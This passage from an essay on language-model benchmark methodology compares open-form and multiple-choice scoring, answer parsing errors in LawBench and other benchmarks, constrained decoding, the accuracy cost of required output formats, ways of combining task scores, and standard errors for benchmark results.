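Nananukul and Kejriwal's models averaged 82.3% with options, so they must have chosen correctly on at least 64% of the questions they got wrong in open form. A model that always eliminated two wrong options and guessed between the other two would get only half of those questions right. On Gringras's MMLU items, by contrast, random guessing among four options on the questions missed in open form would raise accuracy from 76.2% to 82.2%, so guessing could explain about two thirds of the gap between the open and closed scores.

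Cocchieri and colleagues tested elimination more directly by replacing the correct option with "None of the provided options". GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 91% to 64%, although it had given an acceptable answer to 86% of the questions in open form. So on at least a fifth of the questions, it gave an acceptable answer in open form but chose a wrong option when the correct one was missing. This suggests that it often chose the most plausible option instead of working out an answer and looking for it in the list. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also found substantial drops on questions with no correct option.

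The options can contain hints too. With the question completely hidden, GPT-4o scored 37.3% on Singh and colleagues' multiple-choice items, while free answers were almost never right. In Cocchieri and colleagues' version of this test, three newer models scored 39% to 44% on US licensing questions, where random guessing would give 25%. In one item, the options included a foot brace, surgery on the forefoot and reassurance. GPT-5-mini inferred that the hidden question was about a baby with a flexible foot deformity, which usually corrects itself, and chose reassurance.

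Chandak and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to pick answers from the options alone, without seeing the questions. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, up from 23% before this training and against 10% by chance. The options therefore contain more hints than an ordinary model uses. But one can't subtract these percentages from a normal score, because a model that sees the question may not need the hints.

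Options also clarify what answer is expected. Gringras found three MMLU items whose wording still referred to the missing options. Removing these three of the 50 items reduced the gap in the direct test from 8.8 points to 6.0, or by almost a third. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not filter their questions in this way, so some of their 31-point gap probably comes from questions that nobody could answer as intended without the options.

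The remaining explanation is that recognising an answer is easier than producing it. A doctor may fail to recall the name of a rare disease but recognise it in a list of options. The loss among the people in Singh and colleagues' study fits this, but it could also reflect guessing and elimination. These experiments do not isolate recognition, so it is unknown how much of the gap it explains.

Errors in grading the open answers can make the gap look larger or smaller. An independent veterinarian checked 25 rejections and 25 acceptances by Nananukul and Kejriwal's grader and disagreed with none, though one acceptance was borderline. With a sample this small, the true error rate among rejections could still be about 11%, which would explain five or six points of the gap. Fang and colleagues' grader seems instead to have accepted wrong answers. Two resident physicians reviewed a sample of answers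 that automatic scoring could not settle, and confirmed only 68.7% of the matches the grader had accepted. The models' real accuracy without options may therefore have been lower than 57%.

### When rankings change

A lower score in open form doesn't matter much for choosing a model if every model loses the same amount. Two models change places only if the leader's loss exceeds the other's by more than its lead. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, losses ranged from 23.9 to 40.0 points, so models more than 16.1 points apart in closed form could not change places.

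The models ranked similarly in the two formats, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The top four kept their order and the weakest stayed last. But without options, MedGemma 27B dropped from fifth to eighth and GPT-OSS 20B rose from tenth to seventh, turning MedGemma's 8.7-point lead over GPT-OSS into a 1.4-point deficit. In Fang and colleagues' test, removing the options had the opposite effect on these two models, with MedGemma rising from fourth to second and GPT-OSS falling from second to fourth. A ranking from one set of open questions may therefore not hold for another, even within medicine.

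Chandak and colleagues compared the rankings of 17 models on their filtered questions. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings when they had to write answers. Gemma 3 27B and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 based on Llama 70B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, while WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune their proprietary models for chat, which would help with free answers, but they did not test this explanation. The rankings remained stable with three different matching models, so the changes are unlikely to come from bias in one of them.

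The ranking reversed most clearly on sycophancy, where GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 points with answer options and trailed it by 15 without them. A company that wants an assistant to resist a client's mistaken view would therefore choose a different model depending on the test's format. The open version is closer to the assistant's actual work, but its result depends on the judge.

Large differences between models usually remain when the question format changes, but differences of a few points often don't, particularly between models with different kinds of training or different amounts of reasoning. Multiple choice can also hide part of the difference between small and large models. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, the larger model from each company led the smaller one by an average of 10.1 percentage points with answer options and 13.4 without them. The gap may widen partly because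 multiple-choice scores near 100% leave the larger models little room to score higher. It doesn't widen when measured by the odds of a correct answer instead of percentage points.

### The case for closed questions

Cost is now a weak argument for multiple choice, though it used to be the main one. In Chandak and colleagues' test, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when given options. They often solved the problem first, found that their answer was not on the list, and started again.

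A better argument for closed questions is that their scoring doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. A model might get credit from a language-model grader by giving a vague answer or several answers at once, but a choice of option B needs no interpretation. Chandak and colleagues did not test their method against such tricks. They recommend also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that scores high only in open form.

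Closed questions can also cover material that open ones would exclude. Chandak and colleagues' filter removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share of science and technical subjects, where answers are more often unique. In law, where several arguments may be sound, the same filter could remove questions on much of what a lawyer needs to know. A multiple-choice question can still test this material, for example by having the model pick the weakest of four arguments.

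Cocchieri and colleagues treat open answers as the main sign of competence but still consider multiple choice a practical way to screen models. A model that cannot pick the right treatment from four options is a poor candidate for further testing, though options sometimes confused their own small models on questions the models could have answered without them.

Finally, some professional tasks are a choice from a list. Nananukul and Kejriwal left one benchmark out of their open test because its questions ask whether a study supports a claim, and hiding the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" would not have made the task more open. A hospital that wants a model to sort patients into five levels of urgency should test it with those levels in the prompt, because the model will be given them in use. If the hospital wants the model to suggest a diagnosis, it should test the model without listing the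 options.

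## From the model's reply to a score

In every task format, the model returns text, and a program has to find the answer in that text before it can apply a metric. This step is called answer parsing. Parsing mistakes are hard to notice because they lower the score just as wrong answers do.

### How LawBench reads a reply

Suppose a model predicts Chen's prison term and replies, "Chen has already spent 3 months in custody. The full sentence should be 14 months." The prediction is exactly right, but LawBench's program takes the first duration given in months. It therefore reads 3 and computes

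score = 1 − |log(14 + 1) − log(3 + 1)| / log 216 = 0.75

and the correct answer loses a quarter of its points.

In classification tasks, the program searches the reply for the name of every option. If the task has a single answer, a reply that names two options counts as wrong. Otherwise, a model could list every option and always be right. The official accuracy measure of Fei and colleagues also counts a reply that names no option as wrong.

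The table applies these rules to some invented replies, all of them correct.

| Task | Reply | What the program finds | Score out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-option question | "B. Option A ignores the time limit." | A and B | 0 |
| Topic of an inquiry | "This is about a contract, not employment." | Contract, employment | 0 |
| Charges against Chen | "Theft and forging an identity document, but not robbery." | Three charges | 80 |
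| Prison term | "3 months in custody ... 14 months" | 3 months | 75 |

The reply about the charges scores the same as one that wrongly accuses Chen of robbery, because a search for the names of charges ignores the word "not". This can also help a model, since the reply "This is not theft" earns full marks if theft is the only correct charge. A simple search also has trouble when one charge's name contains another's, as "contract fraud" contains "fraud".

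A model that follows the required format avoids most of these problems, but one that explains its answer, as a good lawyer would, is more likely to lose points.

Fei and colleagues published the models' replies along with the scores, so other researchers can check the parsing or try different rules. Stanford AIMS Lab regraded six of the tasks for 51 models with the original code. The lab found that the zero-shot replies on dispute focus followed an older ordering of the questions, and that 12 of the 496 questions had no matching reply. A program that paired replies with questions by position alone could have graded correct replies against the wrong gold answers.

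### Scores below chance

LawBench's abstention rate is the share of items that a model failed to answer, either because it refused or because it misunderstood the instruction. These failures can push a score below random guessing.

On LawBench's four-option case analysis questions, a random guesser would average 25%. Over 500 questions, it would score below 21% only about one time in 50. Two models built for law scored far lower when given no solved example, with Wisdom-Interrogatory at 15.4% and Fuzi-Mingcha at 7.0%. Ignorance of the law can't explain these scores, because a model that knew no law would still score about 25% if it named one option for each question.

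If a model gives a readable answer to a share r of the questions, and a share p of those answers are correct, its score is r × p. A model could score 7% by guessing at random and giving a readable answer to 28% of the questions. A model that gives a readable answer to only 10% of the questions would get the same score if 70% of its readable answers were correct. These two models would differ greatly in legal knowledge, so the score is mainly evidence that Fuzi-Mingcha did not answer in the required way.

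The problem also affects general-purpose models. InternLM2 20B scored 17.4% on the same task, while the smaller InternLM2 7B scored 39.6%. A difference in legal knowledge is unlikely to explain why the larger model scored so much lower.

Benchmark builders can treat an unreadable reply in several ways. Suppose a model gives readable answers to 350 of 500 four-option questions, and 280 of those answers are correct.

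| Treatment of the other 150 replies | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as wrong | 280 / 500 | 56% |
| Pick an option at random | (280 + 150 / 4) / 500 | 63.5% |
| Leave them out | 280 / 350 | 80% |

LawBench counts replies with no usable answer as wrong. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, replaces them with a randomly chosen answer, so a model that never gives a usable answer scores about the same as one that guesses. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out.

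Leaving unreadable replies out of the score is the most generous choice, and it can be misleading if a model tends to produce them on the hardest questions. In the basic maths study, these replies contained contradictory answers, buried the answer in thousands of tokens, or repeated characters endlessly. The paper justifies excluding them because the models were at fault, not the parser. But that seems a good reason to count them against the model, since a user would have no answer either. The choice made little difference in that study, because the parser succeeded on 98.7% of a hand-checked sample of 500 replies.

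Counting unreadable replies as wrong is reasonable when testing a finished system. A benchmark meant to measure legal knowledge should at least report the share of unreadable replies next to the score.

### How much parsing can change a score

For many models and simple formats, parsing failures are now rare. In the *ABCD* experiments, about 98% of replies from most models matched the main parsing rules. But a model that writes its replies in an unusual way can lose almost its entire score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, scored the same replies from the model Primus-Merged in two ways. The model scored 0.3% when the whole answer had to match and 80.0% when only the beginning did. The audit also restored predictions that the scoring had left out and gave them the largest possible error, which lowered scores by up to 85.4 points.

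Parsing can also reverse the ranking of two models. The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares the usual scoring patterns with human judgment. On MMLU, Gemma 3 27B scored higher than Qwen 3 32B under these patterns, but human graders and a language-model judge both ranked Qwen higher. Models format their answers differently, such as in bold, italics or a box, and a fixed set of patterns handles some formats better than others.

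These patterns are usually regular expressions, compact descriptions of the text a program should look for. A common setup tries several, starting with the most reliable. The scoring code for MMLU-Pro, for example, first looks for the phrase "answer is" followed by a letter. If every other pattern fails, the code takes the last stand-alone capital letter from A to J, according to *ABCD*. A reply ending in "I cannot tell" would therefore count as a choice of option I.

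The patterns in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) have a similar weakness. They look for a letter right after the word "answer", so on their own they would extract option W from "My answer would be B". A small language model reads the question and the reply and returns the letter of the chosen option. The program uses the patterns' result only if the model returns no letter.

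Scoring programs can also misread numbers. In German, "2.400 Euro" means two thousand four hundred euros. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a widely available scoring program for multilingual maths problems that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros at the end, so it would read this amount as 2.4. The study replaced the program's rule with a simpler one that takes the last number in the reply. That rule would work for most maths problems, but it would reduce a prediction for Chen of "14 months, of which 3 are already served" to 3.

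A program may find the answer in a reply and still not recognise it as correct. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates these matching errors from parsing failures, and finds that together they substantially lower the measured accuracy of many models. Larger models made fewer formatting errors, but model family also mattered. When extracting answers from a text, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the format almost perfectly, while the smaller Llama 3 models often did not. Comparing model sizes can therefore exaggerate the benefit of size, because smaller models lose points for formatting errors as well as reading errors.

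Better parsing doesn't always change the conclusions, however. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a collection of English and Korean benchmarks whose creators improved their rules for parsing Korean replies and rescored every model. The new ranking correlated at 0.99 with the old one. The creators also read 160 of the replies that the improved program still couldn't parse, and none contained a valid final answer. Parsing errors probably don't affect a ranking much when the models' scores are far apart or their replies fail to parse about equally often. They are most likely to change it when one model formats its answers differently from the others, which an overall failure rate would not show.

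### Constrained decoding

Benchmark builders can avoid many parsing problems by asking for a strict output format, usually JSON. The scoring program then reads only the value of a named field, such as the 14 in `{"months": 14}`. However, the model may break the format or answer less well because it has to follow it.

Constrained decoding, the technique behind schema enforcement, prevents the model from breaking the format. At each step, the program sets the probability of every token that would violate the format to zero, then scales up the others so that they again add up to 1:

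p_constrained(token) = p(token) / total p of all permitted tokens

Suppose the model has written the field name "months" and the format now permits only a number. The model gives a probability of 50% to the word "about", 30% to 14, 10% to 12 and 10% to other words. Only 14 and 12 are numbers, so their probabilities are rescaled to 75% and 25%.

This method checks only whether the next token is permitted, not how likely the model is to finish the permitted answer that begins with it. Suppose a field may contain either "not liable" or "fully liable", but the model's most likely answer without this restriction is "not fully liable". The model begins with "not" 60% of the time and with "fully" 40% of the time. After "not", it would write "fully" 90% of the time and "liable" 10% of the time. After "fully", it would always write "liable".

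| Permitted answer | Probability without the constraint | Share of the permitted answers | Result of constrained decoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not liable | 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% | 13% | 60% |
| Fully liable | 0.4 × 1 = 40% | 87% | 40% |

Once the model has written "not", the format forces it to continue with "liable". The most frequent result is therefore the answer to which the model assigned a much lower probability. More elaborate methods try to reproduce the shares in the third column, but Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) note in *The Format Tax* that doing this exactly takes too much computation, so these methods approximate it. The list of options in the example is also faulty because it omits partial liability.

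### The cost of a required format

The debate about whether formats harm reasoning began mainly with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which reported that format restrictions made models less accurate. According to *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026), Tam and colleagues found losses on reasoning tasks, such as maths problems and tracking shuffled objects, while other early studies found that structured output could help with classification and named-entity recognition. Later work disputed how general the losses were. Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for a causal effect of output format in 48 scenarios and found none in 43.

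To find where the loss comes from, Lee and colleagues tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. The models answered each question freely, then with instructions to use JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with similar instructions plus constrained decoding. Correct answers counted even if their format was invalid, so the comparison isolates the effect on reasoning.

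The six open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 61.5% when they answered freely, 57.3% with the instructions, and 55.7% when constrained decoding was added. The instructions lowered the average by 4.2 points, and blocking tokens lowered it by only another 1.6. Adding examples or a description of the schema to the prompt didn't remove the loss.

The table shows some of the models, averaged over the three kinds of task.

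| Model | Free answer | Change with instructions | Change with constrained decoding too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B (open) | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3 32B (open) | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (open) | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |

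Three of the four closed models lost nothing on average from the instructions. GPT-5.4 Nano did very badly with constrained decoding in formats other than JSON. In XML, its accuracy on maths fell by 59 points because it often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it mainly for constrained JSON. Constrained decoding therefore causes little loss on average, but the loss can be severe for particular combinations of model and format.

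Part of the apparent loss from structured replies came from the scoring. Lee and colleagues first marked the maths answers with a rule-based program and found an average loss of 10.1 points. When a language model compared each answer with the gold answer instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points. The program had rejected "10%" where the gold answer was "10", and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where it was "3,5,7". Such rejections were more common in structured replies, so parsing errors accounted for about a third of the apparent harm to reasoning.

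Lee and colleagues' lenient scoring also hides the main benefit of constrained decoding, which raised the share of valid outputs from the open models from 55.7% to 92.2%. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) uses a stricter metric for small models, under which an answer counts only if it is correct and the JSON is valid with every required field. If correctness and validity were unrelated in Lee and colleagues' results, the strict scores would be

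instructions only: 0.573 × 0.557 = 32%

with constrained decoding: 0.557 × 0.922 = 51%

Constrained decoding would therefore look like a small loss on a lenient benchmark and probably like a large gain on a strict one. A company that feeds the output straight into a database needs the strict score, while a researcher comparing the models' reasoning needs the lenient one.

### Token limits and large schemas

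Fan tested whether the loss depends on how much difficulty a model already has with the task. The main experiment used 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH collection and three prompts. The first was a short instruction to think step by step. The second was a request in ordinary prose for an analysis of the problem, the known values, the approach and a check of each step. The third was a request for the same content in a detailed JSON schema. Comparing the last two prompts separates the effect of JSON from the effect of longer instructions.

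| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose prompt | JSON prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's accuracy was 28 points lower with JSON than with the prose prompt, while Sonnet's was almost unchanged. Fan argues that writing valid JSON uses capacity that a model also needs for reasoning, and that only strong models have enough for both.

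Haiku, though, scored lower with JSON mainly because 49% of its JSON replies reached the limit of 2,048 tokens before they were finished. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%, above the 80.7% for the prose prompt in the main experiment. The token limit also helps explain why Haiku did not score lower with JSON in Lee and colleagues' tests, where the limit was 8,192 tokens and the maths schema had fields only for reasoning and the answer.

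Fan reports no parsing failures, but a reply could be parsed without containing a final answer, because the program took the last number in the text if it found no answer field. A reply that stopped in the middle of a calculation would therefore usually yield a number, though seldom the right one. Of the 49 unfinished replies, 45 counted as wrong. Because the parsing success rate alone can hide this problem, a benchmark should also report how many replies reached the token limit.

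The results for GPT-4o-mini give Fan's explanation better support. None of its replies reached the limit, and increasing the limit raised accuracy only from 34% to 36%. Accuracy also fell as the schema grew, from 58.3% with one reasoning field to 36.3% with the detailed schema. Long schemas may therefore be risky even when there is plenty of room for the reply.

The result for Sonnet is less certain than it looks. When Fan later repeated the test with the detailed schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original batch. Its scores under the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service and kept the original figure. If so, a hosted model's score can fall by 30 points without any change to the test; otherwise, the format may affect Sonnet after all.

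Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from a maths competition. It scored 96.2% with the short prompt and 91.0% with JSON. This seven-problem difference could be due to chance.

### Reasoning first, formatting second

A schema with only an answer field makes a model without hidden reasoning answer before it has worked through the problem. In Fan's experiment, GPT-4o scored 17.0% with such a schema and 58.7% when the schema also had a field for reasoning. Field order matters too, because if the answer field comes first, a model without hidden reasoning can only use the reasoning field to justify the answer it has already given.

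A more thorough solution is to let the model reason in ordinary text and then produce the JSON. Fan asked for both in a single reply, and accuracy on the hard maths problems rose from 54.3% to 82.0% for Haiku and from 37.4% to 56.7% for GPT-4o-mini. The models regained about 80% and 87%, respectively, of the accuracy they had lost compared with the short prompt. Dividing the work into two phases may also have helped them for reasons unrelated to JSON.

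Lee and colleagues used two separate calls. The open models first answered freely, then received their own answer with a request to put it in the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in two. Letting the models use hidden reasoning before a single structured reply raised accuracy more on average, by 9.2 points instead of 6.8, but significantly lowered it in 11 combinations.

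In some combinations, the two calls produced a higher score than a free answer alone. Reformatting should not make an answer more correct, so the second call probably did more than reformat, for example by choosing an option when the first reply had named none. Benchmark builders who use this method should compare the two replies to see how often the answer changed.

A required format can also make free text worse. Lee and colleagues had models write documents in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting, and asked a judge to rate the writing. Qwen3 8B's rating fell by 13.7 points out of 100 when it wrote directly in LaTeX, and by 6.1 when it wrote freely and then converted the text. The ratings hardly changed when the researchers removed the markup before judging, so the judge was not merely reacting to the LaTeX commands. If a benchmark asks for Chen's letter of advice inside a markup template,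 the template may therefore be partly responsible for a poor letter.

Two calls cost more and take longer than one. In a benchmark, the second call can go to a separate model that extracts the answer from the tested model's free-form reply, as in the study of chatbot interfaces. The tested model then doesn't have to follow a format, but the score depends on the separate model extracting the answer correctly.

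### Legal, medical and financial texts

The experiments on reasoning loss mostly used maths, science and logic, where an answer often depends on a long chain of steps. Reading a name or a date from a judgment takes less reasoning, and Lee and colleagues expect that the loss may be smaller on simpler extraction tasks. Their results are therefore a reason to test for the effect on professional texts, but they do not show how large it is there.

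Fan's tests include 100 multiple-choice law questions from MMLU-Pro. JSON raised Haiku's accuracy on them by 15 points but lowered its accuracy on physics questions by 13. Fan suggests that the schema led the model to examine each option in turn, which suits legal questions better than physics problems that need a continuous derivation. One run on 100 exam questions is weak evidence about law in general, but it suggests that a schema can act as a useful checklist, for example by making a model consider each element of an offence before it names the charge.

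The medical evidence is mostly about whether models follow the required format. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), several models turned doctors' notes into JSON for health records and billing codes. A very common error was wrapping the JSON in a formatting tag. Some models also added helpful remarks that made the reply invalid. Only a small Llama model produced faulty JSON, leaving out commas in two replies. A program could remove the tags and remarks, so rejecting replies that contain them would be a poor test of whether the model had understood the note.

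Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) show in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* that the software around a model can change its score on business documents. They gave the same model 300 tasks, including invented invoices and questions about company policies, and ran each task three times through six setups. Five setups used popular libraries for building language-model applications, and one used the provider's interface directly. Overall, only 68.4% of the outputs fitted the schema. With three of the libraries, nearly all of them did, and average quality was between 0.91 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other setups did much worse. If a benchmark tested each model through a different library, readers could easily mistake the effect of the library for a difference between models.

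Outputs that fit the schema still contained many errors, especially in the invoice and policy tasks, so valid JSON is poor evidence that a value such as an invoice total is correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found the same problem with other material. Nearly all the models it tested could produce valid JSON, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right from text and 23.7% from audio.

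Shapiro and colleagues required structured output in every setup, so their results don't show whether the model would have read the invoices better without it. A benchmark builder could test this on legal texts by asking for the charges in the same 500 cases as plain text, as JSON alone, and as reasoning followed by JSON, with the same token limit. Lawyers could then read a sample of the replies to separate wrong charges from correct ones that the program had misread.

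## Combining scores from different formats

LawBench ranks models by the plain average of their scores on its 20 tasks. Qwen 1.5 72B leads GPT-4 by 56.3 to 52.4 when neither is given solved examples. Every score runs from 0 to 100, but an 80 on one metric can be much harder to achieve than an 80 on another.

### What a score of 80 means

The table compares three LawBench tasks. The last column gives the best zero-shot score among the eight models in the main table.

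| Task and metric | What 80 means | Score without any skill | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case analysis, accuracy | Four out of five answers are right | 25 | 70.4 |
| Prison term without article text, log distance | Predictions are typically off by a factor of 2.9 | Unknown, possibly about 80 | 82.6 |
| Consultation, ROUGE-L | The wording is nearly the same as the gold answer's | Unknown, but above 0 | 24.3 |

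A score of 80 in case analysis would be a very good result for these models. In predicting prison terms, the same score may be no better than a constant guess would get. In consultation, it would suggest that the model had memorised the answer.

A point is also worth more on some tasks than on others. In Hu and colleagues' tests on LawBench, Qwen3 235B scored 85.7 on predicting prison terms and Llama 3.1 405B scored 80.7. If every reply was readable, Qwen3's typical error was a factor of 2.2 and Llama's was a factor of 2.8, which is a substantial difference. On finding the applicable articles of law, Qwen3 scored 86.5 and Llama scored 30.6. In an average of the two tasks, the articles task would contribute 11 times as much to Qwen3's lead as the prison terms task.

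A plain average gives every task the same nominal weight, but tasks whose scores vary more between models have more effect on the ranking. Among the eight models, scores on case analysis range over 63 points, which can move the overall average by 3.2 points. Scores on prison terms without the article text range over less than 7 points and can move it by only 0.3. The prison-term tasks raise every model's average but barely change the ranking.

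How a benchmark's material is divided into tasks also affects the combined score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, points out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves essentially doubles its weight. In LawBench, two nearly identical prison-term tasks together make up a tenth of the overall score.

### LawBench regrouped by format

Fei and colleagues publish averages for each level of legal thinking but not for each format. The format averages below are newly calculated from their zero-shot scores on the individual tasks.

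| Model | Single-label (5 tasks) | Multi-label (4) | Regression (3) | Extraction (3) | Generation (5) | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 57.8 | 65.5 | 78.7 | 61.8 | 30.6 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4 | 50.1 | 60.8 | 80.7 | 66.1 | 22.6 | 52.4 |
| InternLM2 7B | 43.2 | 57.8 | 72.3 | 45.0 | 23.4 | 45.8 |
| InternLM2 20B | 31.6 | 58.9 | 76.1 | 25.8 | 22.0 | 40.5 |
| StableBeluga2 | 35.9 | 37.2 | 66.0 | 53.1 | 19.9 | 39.2 |
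| Fuzi-Mingcha | 12.4 | 31.6 | 66.7 | 49.8 | 24.7 | 33.0 |
| Wisdom-Interrogatory | 14.0 | 30.2 | 59.6 | 33.0 | 31.9 | 31.4 |
| LexiLaw | 17.9 | 21.0 | 62.9 | 35.1 | 21.6 | 28.8 |

The leading model depends on the task format. Qwen leads on both kinds of classification, GPT-4 leads on regression and extraction, and Wisdom-Interrogatory leads on generation, although it ranks seventh overall.

Generation accounts for 2.0 points of Qwen's 3.9-point overall lead over GPT-4. More than half of those 2.0 points come from proofreading, where GPT-4 lost points for making unrequested edits. The overall score therefore overstates Qwen's advantage for a law firm that doesn't need proofreading.

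Even an average within one format can mix very different metrics. Wisdom-Interrogatory's regression average is 21 points below GPT-4's, although the two models score within about two points of each other on both prison-term tasks. Nearly all of the gap comes from criminal damages, the only regression task that Fei and colleagues score by accuracy.

Format also distorts the comparison between levels, because the three regression tasks, which have high scores, are all at the applying level. All eight models score higher on applying the law than on memorising it, which would be odd if applying the law requires knowing it first. Without the regression tasks, Qwen's average for applying falls from 61.2 to 50.8, below its memorising score of 52.8. The order also reverses for StableBeluga2 and Wisdom-Interrogatory, and the gap shrinks for the other five models.

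A fairer comparison keeps the format the same. LawBench's knowledge questions (memorising) and case analysis questions (applying) both come from the judicial examination, have four options and are scored by accuracy. Qwen scored 76.4 on knowledge and 70.4 on case analysis, and GPT-4 scored 55.2 and 48.6. None of the eight models did better on case analysis than on knowledge, so the apparent ease of applying the law is probably mostly due to how the tasks are scored.

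### Rescaling, ranks and profiles

One remedy is to rescale each score between a baseline, such as random guessing, and a ceiling, such as the score of an expert:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

In case analysis, guessing scores 25 and the maximum is 100. Rescaling the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and the maximum stays at 100 changes Qwen's score from 70.4 to 60.5 and GPT-4's from 48.6 to 31.5. This makes it clearer how little GPT-4 gained over guessing.

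The rescaled score depends heavily on the baseline. When predicting prison terms without the article text, GPT-4 scored 82.6 and Qwen 81.3. If a constant guess scored 75, their rescaled scores would be 30 and 25. If it scored 80, they would be 13 and 7, and GPT-4 would look about twice as good as Qwen. Free-text tasks also need a measured ceiling. To get one, a benchmark builder would have to have a second lawyer answer the consultation questions, then compute the ROUGE-L between the two lawyers' answers.

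In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) object that rescaling still ignores how difficult each task is. Rescaling also doesn't work for metrics without an upper limit, such as the squared log error that Hu and colleagues use for LegalBench's tax task. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues propose combining ranks instead. The ideal combined ranking, called the Kemeny consensus, disagrees with the task rankings on the fewest pairs of systems. Finding it is generally too slow with many systems, so they approximate it with the Borda count, which adds up each system's ranks over all tasks.

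Their small example has three systems and six tasks. If lower scores are better, system A has the best total, 16.7 against 20.2 for system C, mainly because scores on one task are between 10 and 15 while scores on some others are below 1. But C is best on three tasks and has the lowest sum of ranks.

They also simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and replaced the scores on some tasks with scores that put the systems in reverse order. The ranking by averages was ruined after two to five tasks were corrupted, and the ranking by their best rank-based method after 10 or 11. The test somewhat favours ranks because the corrupted scores were also more widely spread than the others, and ranks are meant to avoid the distortion that differences in spread cause in averages.

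The Borda count changes the order of the eight LawBench models in only one place, moving Wisdom-Interrogatory (average rank 5.6) ahead of Fuzi-Mingcha (5.9). Fuzi-Mingcha was ahead in the ordinary average because it scored 97.6 on reading comprehension, where it may have trained on the test questions. In a ranking, such a score can count for no more than a first place on one task.

Ranks discard the size of each lead. If GPT-4 and Qwen were the only two models, GPT-4's lead of 1.3 points on prison terms would count as much as Qwen's lead of 21.8 points on case analysis. Each wins ten of the 20 tasks, so the Borda count for the two alone is a tie. With all eight models, Qwen leads with an average rank of 2.2 against GPT-4's 2.5. The scores of the six weaker models break the tie, although they are not evidence of which of the top two is better at law. The method also requires a score for every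 model on every task, and *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) notes that extending it to missing scores is not straightforward.

The simplest remedy is to publish a profile, like the table of format averages, and leave the weighting to the reader. A profile doesn't produce a single winner, which is a drawback for a leaderboard, but a court that wants to fill a database from judgments can look at the extraction score and ignore the rest. A profile seems the best choice for most readers with a particular use in mind, provided they can also see the scores for individual tasks.

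### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are only a sample of those it could have asked, so another 500 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, for a score based on right and wrong answers:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of an accuracy score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With 500 questions and 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.25 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, from 45.6% to 54.4%. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.8 points.

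For fractional scores, such as ROUGE-L or F1 for each document, the standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n. It is usually smaller than the result of the formula for right and wrong answers. If LawBench's prison-term scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, for example, the standard error would be 0.7 points, and GPT-4's lead of 1.3 points over Qwen could still be due to chance.

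Asking several questions about the same text increases the standard error of a score. Miller reports results for a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The simple formula, which treats the questions as independent, gives a standard error of 0.44 points, but taking the groups into account raises it to 1.34. A legal benchmark with ten questions about each judgment would have the same problem.

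The difference between two models has its own standard error:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors, and r is the correlation between their scores on the same questions. If r is 0 and both standard errors are 2.2, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, and only a difference of more than about 6.2 points is statistically significant. If r is 0.5, because the models tend to find the same questions hard, a difference of 4.4 points is enough. GPT-4 leads Qwen by 5.0 points on classifying the topic of an inquiry, so whether that lead is significant depends on r, which can be computed only from the results on each question.

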